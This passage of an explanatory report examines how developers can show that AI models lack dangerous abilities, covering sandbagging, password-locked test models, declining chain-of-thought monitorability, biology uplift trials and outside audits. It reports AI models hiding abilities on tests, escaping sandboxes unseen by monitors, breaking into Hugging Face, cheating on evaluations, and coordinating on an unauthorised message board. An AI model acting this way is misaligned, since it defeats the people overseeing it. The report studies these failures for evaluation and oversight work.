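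The detection rate is an estimate. If the procedure finds the ability in nine of ten control runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is only 61%. At that rate, the odds would be multiplied by 0.39 rather than 0.1, and the undecided reviewer would end at 28% instead of 9%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 90%, the developer needs 29 control runs in a row without a miss, because a procedure with a 90% detection rate would achieve that just under 5% of the time (0.9^29).

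The choice of control matters as much as the number of runs. As in heart-rhythm studies, a control far above the threshold does little to show that the test would catch a model just above it. The developer also has to check how often the procedure reports a dangerous ability in a model that lacks it, which can happen if the model found the answers somewhere. If this false-positive rate is 10%, the factors in the table rise to 0.11 and 0.78. Kaur considers the rate harder to measure than the detection rate, but a developer can use a cautious upper limit instead, which makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

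### Controls when a model may hide its ability

Sandbagging is when a model performs below its ability on a test, whether by its own strategy, by its developer's design or by accident. As an example of the accidental kind, Taylor and colleagues mention failed attempts to remove dangerous knowledge, which may suppress the knowledge without deleting it. They also warn that models can already adjust their performance to resemble weaker systems and behave differently during tests.

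A positive control that does its best gives too high a detection rate for a model that doesn't. Suppose the procedure detects 90% of capable models that do their best but only 10% of those that hide their ability, and the reviewer thinks a capable model has a 25% chance of hiding it. The chance that a capable model passes undetected is then

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

instead of 0.1, so the undecided reviewer ends at 23%. Repetition helps much less than before. After five runs that find nothing, a capable model that does its best is almost ruled out, but one that hides its ability would still pass all five with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. The reviewer's estimate stays at about 13%. Developers therefore need a second control, a model that has the ability and is known to hide it.

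Researchers make such controls by training a model to do badly unless its input contains a password. They can use the password to measure the hidden ability, then check whether someone without the password would have noticed that ability.

### Can evaluators tell which models are hiding something?

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested this with a game. One team prepared five models. Two hid abilities behind a password, and three hid nothing but had odd habits or an altered design that could make them look suspicious. A second team of three or four people had to identify the hiding models. It had 160 person-hours to read test records, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train them. The table shows how confident the second team was that each model was hiding something.

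| Model | What it really did | Confidence without training | Confidence with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid abilities on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid only its hacking ability | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the team classified one model correctly. It flagged all three honest models and judged only Cedar fit for release. With training, it classified two correctly, while tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three on average. A flag from this team was very weak evidence that a model was hiding ability, because in both rounds the team flagged honest models at least as often as hiding ones.

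The team's one useful signal in the first round came from a probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probe gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but it also reacted to harmless habits in other models, and the team did not trust it enough to use it as evidence.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate. The other team had also trained the models directly to hide their abilities. This is closer to what a dishonest developer might do than to a model working out its own reasons to do badly. A model that did so might be easier to catch if it wrote those reasons down.

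### What further training recovers, and when it fails

Training on one correct solution worked much better than looking for signs of deception. After this training, Cedar scored higher than it did when given its password. The team ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking tasks, but the researchers tried it after the game and got the 35-point gain. The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the training must have added some skill as well as uncovering hidden ability.

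It failed in these cases:

- Training Oak on other kinds of tasks did not reveal its hacking ability, whereas Cedar, which hid its abilities broadly, improved on many tasks at once.
- Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not raise the scores of any of them, and it lowered most scores.
- Honest models sometimes improved too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

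The last problem matters more to an investigator who wants to know whether a model is deceptive than to a developer who claims that a model cannot do something. The developer needs the model's highest score, whether the model was hiding the ability, had misunderstood the task or learned a little from the training. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to developers for the same reason, although training that stops a model from hiding an ability does not reliably show whether it was hiding one.

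The method requires a correct solution to a task very much like the one in the test, which is hardest to obtain for the most dangerous tasks. A stronger model can write one for a hacking exercise, but nobody should write one for a novel biological weapon, and the results with Oak suggest that a solution to a safer substitute may not be enough. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability strategically, and the experiment used tasks with clear correct answers. Its results therefore support further training as a minimum precaution, but a developer cannot assume that this training will always recover a model's full ability.

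### Models that are harder to oversee

When a model fails a task, testers can read its written reasoning, or chain of thought, to see whether it tried. This check has become less reassuring since early 2026. In March of that year, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. But in May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that the means of overseeing AI systems would probably weaken.

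AISI followed this up with measurements, which it published on 2 December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student at most 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also decide to do badly on a test without leaving a record of the decision. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when researchers told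 them to, though this was still difficult over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

In a separate simulation, AISI told models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for a newer model whose developer AISI did not name. The Mythos figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour takes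 long reasoning or is hard to conceal.

The results on test awareness are the most relevant to claims of absence. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes it hard to rule out that the model held back, though it does not show that it did. A tester would normally compare these runs with runs in which the model did not suspect a test. Out of 500 runs, only about 20 would be of that kind, and if the model failed in all 20, the tester could rule out only success rates above 14%. The tester also could not be sure that the model suspected nothing in those 20, since it may not have written its suspicion down.

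Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Their study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as their basic training improves, and that later training can give them more control over what they do write. The researchers call both measures imperfect.

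### What the July 2026 incident means for test scores

In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI used only for research. OpenAI said it had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' true ability, and that the models broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions while trying to solve the test.

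A score that includes stolen solutions overstates how well the model can do the tasks in the test, but it may understate how dangerous the model is, because breaking into a real company is harder than many of the exercises. The model could have carried out the same break-in and still received an official score of zero.

If agents share what they learn, a thousand runs are not a thousand independent trials, and the rule of three no longer applies. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had earlier signs of this. According to a timeline cited in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, models in training had used shared systems to cheat weeks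 before, after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. The company fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, and the agents set up a new channel within days.

Cheating can make a score meaningless even when it stays inside the test. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. The result depended heavily on how METR counted those cases. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers leave those tasks out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. If the threshold were 45%, the developer could decide whether the model fell below it by choosing how to count cheating. Counting cheating as failure is the lenient choice for a claim that an ability is absent,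 even though it looks strict, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. It would be better to close the loophole and rerun those tasks.

In another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Making a test safer can keep it from drawing out a model's full ability. AISI had given agents internet access in its cyber tests because attackers would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access that AISI put in place before resuming most testing. The limits were necessary,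 but a model that fails without the internet might succeed with it. A developer that tests under such limits has to state them, and its claim that a capability is absent can cover only attackers who face the same limits.

### How far the comparison with cars goes

Some lessons from the Volkswagen scandal apply to AI. Testers should keep some tests secret and vary them, as the EPA did after the scandal, and they should measure behaviour in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory. Carmakers must declare every condition in which software weakens the emission controls. Similarly, AI developers could declare all training that might lower a model's scores on dangerous tasks, including training to refuse requests or to forget dangerous knowledge. Testers would then know which effects to reverse before measuring the model's ability.

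The road test is harder to apply to AI models. Volkswagen's software checked a few signals that its engineers had chosen. A model can infer that it is being tested from anything in the task, and its developer may not know which clue revealed the test. The model may also recognise the measuring instrument, as if a car detected the equipment attached to its exhaust and cut its emissions in response. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网, and OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

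Dangerous AI capabilities are also harder to observe in normal use than vehicle emissions. A diesel with weakened controls emits NOx on every trip, so anyone with a portable instrument can measure it. A model that could help make a weapon shows no sign of this while answering ordinary questions, and months of normal use may pass before anyone asks for such help. Testers therefore have to create the dangerous situation themselves, and a test realistic enough to be convincing may cause real harm.

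AI developers have one advantage over car regulators. They can copy a model, train the copy on a dangerous task and see how well it then performs. They learn more from this than from watching the original in normal use.

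## Human trials of how much a model helps

Training a copy of a model shows what the model can do, but someone who wants to misuse it still has to understand its advice and, for laboratory work, carry it out by hand. Some absence claims therefore concern uplift, which is how much more people achieve with a model than without it. The developer claims that uplift is zero or small for a stated group and task.

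Test scores are a poor substitute for measuring how much a model helps people. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But nobody knew whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work they previously could not do.

### How an uplift trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with the internet and the leading models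 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't.

The participants had three core tasks that served as a safe proxy for making a dangerous virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that carries the gene for a glowing protein. They worked alone for eight weeks, with goals and safety training but no instructions. The models ran without their usual filters for dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked the control group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines.

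The people who measured the results did not know which group a sample came from, because two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together. Before the participants started, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. They lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the study, but before they knew who was in which group.

### What a non-significant result left open

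Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a regulator had treated "no significant difference" as a pass, a model that doubled those odds would have passed 64% of the time. A drug at the drug regulator's margin passes 2.5% of the time.

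The same data look more reassuring in percentage points. A standard interval for the difference between the two rates runs from about −10 to +7 points. A developer who had set a margin of 10 points in advance could therefore have ruled out a larger uplift, but not with a margin of 5 points. Ten points is a generous margin when only 6.6% succeed without help, because it allows the success rate to more than double.

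The number of people that such a claim requires follows from the margin. Let *p* be the success rate in the control group and *M* the margin, and suppose that the model makes no difference at all. For a one-sided error of 5% and 80% power, each group needs

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*M*²

people. With a control rate of 10%, this gives:

| Uplift to exclude | People per group |
|---|---|
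| 10 points | 112 |
| 5 points | 446 |
| 2 points | 2,783 |
| 1 point | 11,129 |

The trial has to be even larger if the model helps slightly. Ruling out a 5-point gain takes about 446 people per group if the model adds nothing, but about 1,344 if it truly adds 2 points, because the trial then has to distinguish 2 from 5 rather than 0 from 5.

Other results from the laboratory trial suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with AI, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because that interval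 includes both no effect and a more than doubled success rate, the estimate is weak evidence of uplift and does not show that uplift is absent.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Some readers took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire only through practice. If so, models would remain of little use to novices even as they got better at answering questions. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

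In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces and later used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

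If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better with their hands. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger uplift even if novices' manual skills are no better.

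Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so a novice's failure at a harder procedure may offer little reassurance.

### What the other biology trials found

Most trials have asked people to write plans or answer questions rather than do laboratory work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public trials of AI help with harmful tasks. The table shows the main biology trials from that list. Each result is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it, so 1 means no uplift.

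| Trial | Participants | Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | Models from summer 2023 | 0.94, not significant (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Research steps towards a biological threat | GPT-4 | 1.15, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Number not published | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1, significant |
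| Anthropic, 2025 | Number not published | The same | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Number not published | The same | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5, significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Number not published | Reconstruct a virus | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 |

The two trials from 2024 could have missed large effects. RAND, a research organisation, had only four to six teams in each condition. A comparison of five teams with five others has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average team with the model would outscore about 98% of the teams without it. OpenAI compared groups of 25, which have the same chance of detecting a difference if the average participant with the model would outscore about 79% of those without it. Both trials also used models that are now more than three years old, so even convincing evidence that those models didn't help would be weak evidence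 about current ones.

People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70% higher than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without the number of participants or a confidence interval, a reader cannot tell whether the true uplift is likely closer to zero or to Claude Opus 4's.

Other studies show how much the result depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on biology questions and programming tasks at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices lost some of the benefit by using them badly. A small laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave some novices OpenAI's o1 and others only the internet. With ten participants,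 it was far too small to produce a statistically significant result, but the researchers argued that watching how people use a model is valuable in itself. Such observation can reveal why a model fails to help, but it cannot establish an upper limit on how much the model helps.

### Two developers' trials from 2026

Amazon ran by far the largest trial, with 527 participants, and decided in advance what would count as uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants had some relevant education but were not experts. Of these, 139 were in biology. Some wrote an attack plan with an unreleased model and some with only the internet, and a third of them first wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had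 used the model.

Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if the model improved both new plans and revised ones on the same measure. Each improvement had to be at least 10% of the scale and statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The model gave no material uplift for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but it did for radiological ones. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in a second test.

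Amazon fixed the rule in advance, so it couldn't choose a convenient one afterwards, and the radiological finding shows that a model could fail it. But the default conclusion under the rule is still that there is no uplift. If the model's true effect on some measure is exactly 10% of the scale, an estimate will fall below 10% about half the time, and the model passes on that measure if either of the two estimates does. It is even more likely to pass because the effect must also be statistically significant to count against it. Under a reversed test, Amazon could have claimed that uplift was absent only if the upper confidence bound on every measure was below 10%.

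Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides weaker evidence. In November 2026, the company tested its open-weight model Beam in a trial with 20 people, comparing it with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already public. Most scores were zero, and Reflection AI interpreted the lack of a significant difference between the models as no material uplift. But when nearly everyone fails, the task may be too hard to reveal a difference. If ten people use a model and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. The trial also compared Beam only with Kimi K3, so it didn't measure how much Beam helps people beyond what they could do with the internet alone.

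### A proposal for stricter trials

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift trials to follow common rules. They recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers. They also recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, if possible with a national AI safety institute that can keep dangerous details secret and review the method before the trial starts.

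The statistical advice for these trials is based on the view that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. A trial should have 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that matters for safety, so that a non-significant result gives some evidence against an uplift of that size. To claim absence, researchers should also run an equivalence test against limits set beforehand. Only the upper limit matters for safety, since a model that hinders attackers is not dangerous.

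Their example of the smallest uplift of concern is a ratio of 5, far looser than the 1.3 the FDA allowed for heart attacks. The laboratory trial would pass with that margin, because its upper bound was 2.62. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of that trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Few people would call a model harmless if it doubled that risk, so a developer who adopts this margin needs a better reason than its use as an example.

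A ratio is also unreliable when success is rare. If nobody in the control group succeeds, Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite and as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. But if the groups are the same size and only one person in the whole trial succeeds, there is a 50% chance that person was in the model group even if the model made no difference.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) would make uplift harder to establish. It recommends a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about what AI causes, because false findings could set bad precedents in a young field. A trial with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 50% power at the 0.5% level. This caution makes sense for claims that AI makes workers more productive, but in tests for dangerous uplift it would let more harmful models pass unless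 researchers demand equally strong evidence before concluding that uplift is absent.

### How far the results carry over

A trial can overestimate or underestimate what real attackers could do with a model's help. Participants in the laboratory trial were given materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which made success easier than it would be for a novice at home. But they could work only four hours a day and could not study between sessions, while a determined attacker might work for months. They were also paid volunteers, and some made little use of the models. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect in the real world.

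Another problem is that people in the control group may use AI too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that anyone can use a chatbot at home, whereas people in a drug trial cannot easily get the drug elsewhere. If a fifth of the control group secretly gets the full benefit of AI, a true uplift of 10 points will be measured as 8. In the laboratory trial, only four people in the control group admitted to using AI for the study, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

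Results for novices also do not apply to experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists. They averaged 0.64 with AI help and 0.37 with the internet alone, a significant difference, although even the best plans were not fully workable. GovAI wants researchers to start testing designs for expert trials now, because these trials will be much harder to run.

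Trials are also slow. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. GPT-5 came out two weeks before it ended, and the researchers added it to the models available. The paper appeared six months after the last session, and by December 2026 most of the models tested were about a year and a half old. GovAI suggests running a trial every six months, separately from product releases, and considers skilled staff harder to find than money. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using existing trials to work out how test scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. That would be much faster, but there are too few comparable trials to establish the relationship, and high test scores led forecasters to expect far more uplift than the laboratory trial found.

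Many developers also publish too little. Of the nine trials that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four were reported without the number of participants, and only one was published with its data. Meta reported no significant uplift in a trial of help with chemical and biological attacks but gave no figures. Developers have good reason to withhold participants' plans, but the number of people in each group, the average scores and the confidence intervals would not help an attacker.

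### A limit for a defined group

Trials are still useful despite these problems, provided that the developer claims no more than the trial measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. For the laboratory trial, the claim would be roughly that, among novices with at most two weeks of relevant experience, access to the leading models of mid-2025 changed the share who completed three core tasks within eight weeks by −1 percentage point (95% interval −10 to +7), compared with the internet alone.

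Such a claim limits one part of the risk. It contradicts the view that the models of 2025 turned most beginners into competent virologists, which their test scores might have suggested. The limit also remains useful for open-weight models of similar ability, because people can keep using them for years. A developer who relies on it for such a model has to show that the model is no more helpful than the ones in the trial, and that better tools have not since made it more helpful.

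## What outside auditors can see, and who pays them

An AI developer decides what to publish from its uplift trials and from most of its other evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Readers can check the arithmetic in a published report, but only someone with access to the company can find out whether the figures are right, whether any are missing, and whether the reported safeguards were switched on.

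### How much inspectors see in each field

The older regimes differ widely in how much access they give, and AI developers mostly decide for themselves.

| | Drugs (United States) | Cars (United States and EU) | Pay (Iceland until September 2026) | AI models (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Results for every patient | The maker's test files and declared software strategies | The employer's pay analysis and a sample of jobs | What the developer agrees to show |
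| The product | Samples of the drug | Cars from the factory and from owners | Not applicable | Public models, and unreleased ones by agreement |
| Premises and staff | Hospitals, laboratories and factories | Factories and laboratories | A short visit, with some staff interviews | By agreement, as at Anthropic since October 2026 |
| Unannounced checks | Yes at factories, seldom at trial sites | Yes, on cars borrowed from owners | No | None required |
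| Who chooses the auditor | Nobody: the FDA reviews every drug | The EPA in the US; in the EU, the maker picks a national authority | The employer | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | The maker, through a fixed fee, and taxpayers | The maker, through official fees, and taxpayers | The employer | Donors, governments or the developer |
| Sanction for a false claim | Refusal, withdrawal, prosecution | Recall, heavy fines, prosecution | Loss of the certificate | Fines under some laws |

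The FDA receives each patient's results, so its statisticians can repeat a drug maker's main analyses. Inspectors visit some of the participating hospitals and compare the submitted figures with the medical records. In 2010, an FDA reviewer read individual patient files from a large trial of rosiglitazone and concluded that investigators had too often settled doubtful cases in the drug's favour. The agency had a team at Duke University judge the cases again, and the new result, in 2013, was close to the original. Neither review would have been possible with only the published averages.

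Drug makers pay for much of the FDA's drug review work. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for an application with new clinical data was about $4.7 million. But a maker cannot take its application to a more lenient agency, and it pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

Vehicle regulators can measure the product themselves. The EPA retests some new models in its own laboratory before certifying them, and authorities in Europe and America borrow used cars from their owners, so the maker cannot prepare them. In the EU, a maker may choose which country's authority approves a model and pays that authority's fees, so an authority with a reputation for strictness could lose business. Since 2020 the European Commission has therefore been able to test cars itself and fine a maker up to €30,000 per car. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in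 criminal and civil penalties, in addition to the cost of buying back cars.

Icelandic employers chose and paid their own certifiers. The certifiers worked under temporary licences instead of full accreditation, and the main evaluation of the system found that some looked more closely than others.

### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient, but it is hard to tell how lenient it is from its audits alone. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured this leniency.

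Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have their emissions audited every year. Each plant hired an auditor, paid it directly and passed its report to the state regulator. The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system, which ran for two years:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
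- independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the exhaust. According to independent measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where real measurements would rarely cluster.

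These two percentages show that a clean report was weak evidence of compliance. Out of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report but only 41 complied, so at least 52 of the 93 clean reports (56%) were false. A regulator who knew nothing about a plant would have put the chance of a violation at 59%, and a clean report should have lowered that estimate by at most 3 points.

Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its most severe penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations.

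The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks. False readings were easy to recognise because two engineers with the same instrument at the same chimney should get about the same number. AI auditing often lacks this advantage.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its policy requires an outside review of the report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. A model that helps people build biological weapons would not trigger a review by itself, however heavily Anthropic redacted the evidence. Under the policy, the company's own officers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body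 meant to be independent of shareholders, decide whether the redactions are that serious.

According to a change log from Anthropic (2026), the trust has also been able to request a review since 29 April 2026, and it must approve the reviewers.

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but its policy sets some strict limits on whom it can choose. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, live with or be in a relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The policy does not specify who pays for the review.

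Reviewers receive the whole report, with nothing removed except what the law requires, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They have to judge both the argument and the redactions. They see far more than the public does, but still mainly a document. The policy says only that Anthropic expects to spend some time answering follow-up questions. It does not entitle a reviewer to run the models, open the raw test results or interview staff.

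About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not assess whether the results were good, just as Icelandic certification did not assess the pay gap. As an internal safeguard, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously.

### What METR has been allowed to examine

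METR has done most of the published outside reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models themselves that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report and agreed with the conclusion.

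In early 2026, METR also received the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). METR reviewed a first version dated 11 February and a revised one dated 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. It also doubted whether the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough. A review can improve a safety argument before many people rely on it, even if the reviewer sees little beyond the text and the company's answers.

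METR's later work shows how differently the terms can be drawn:

| | Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Review of misalignment section, October 2026 | Team inside Anthropic, since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Internal models with their raw reasoning, and non-public information on their use and monitoring | One internal report | Internal tools and staff, much as for Anthropic's own risk teams |
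| Can the company stop publication? | No, but it could withdraw before releasing any information | Yes, though it did not | No |
| Can the company redact? | Yes, any non-public information about itself | Yes, though it did not | Yes, within categories agreed in advance |

### A pilot that companies could leave silently

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and described how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a joint public one.

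METR concluded that the AI agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months. This is a claim of limited ability from someone other than the developer, which is rare in this field.

The companies could not veto the joint report, but any of them could have left the pilot without public notice before approving the use of its information. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the published findings cover every company that began. If twelve companies took part in such an exercise, four had a serious problem and two of those four withdrew, the public would see a rate of two in ten (20%) instead of four in twelve (33%). Drug regulators would not accept a trial that its sponsor could remove from the record after seeing the first results.

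METR disclosed the other compromises. Companies could remove or anonymise their non-public information, and the report mentions such changes only where METR thought them highly relevant to the conclusions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected such decisions. Companies can have this influence without paying the auditor, because an auditor that needs a company's permission to do its work depends on the company almost as much as one that needs its fees.

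### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than 60 pages to the risk that a misaligned model causes catastrophic harm. Its argument has eight claims. One, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is a claim that an ability is absent. Others concern the models' goals and the company's monitoring. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low.

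Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, a property that drug researchers call assay sensitivity.

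Their reason for agreeing also holds only for a short time. If a model is safe because it cannot do much harm, each more capable successor needs a new safety argument.

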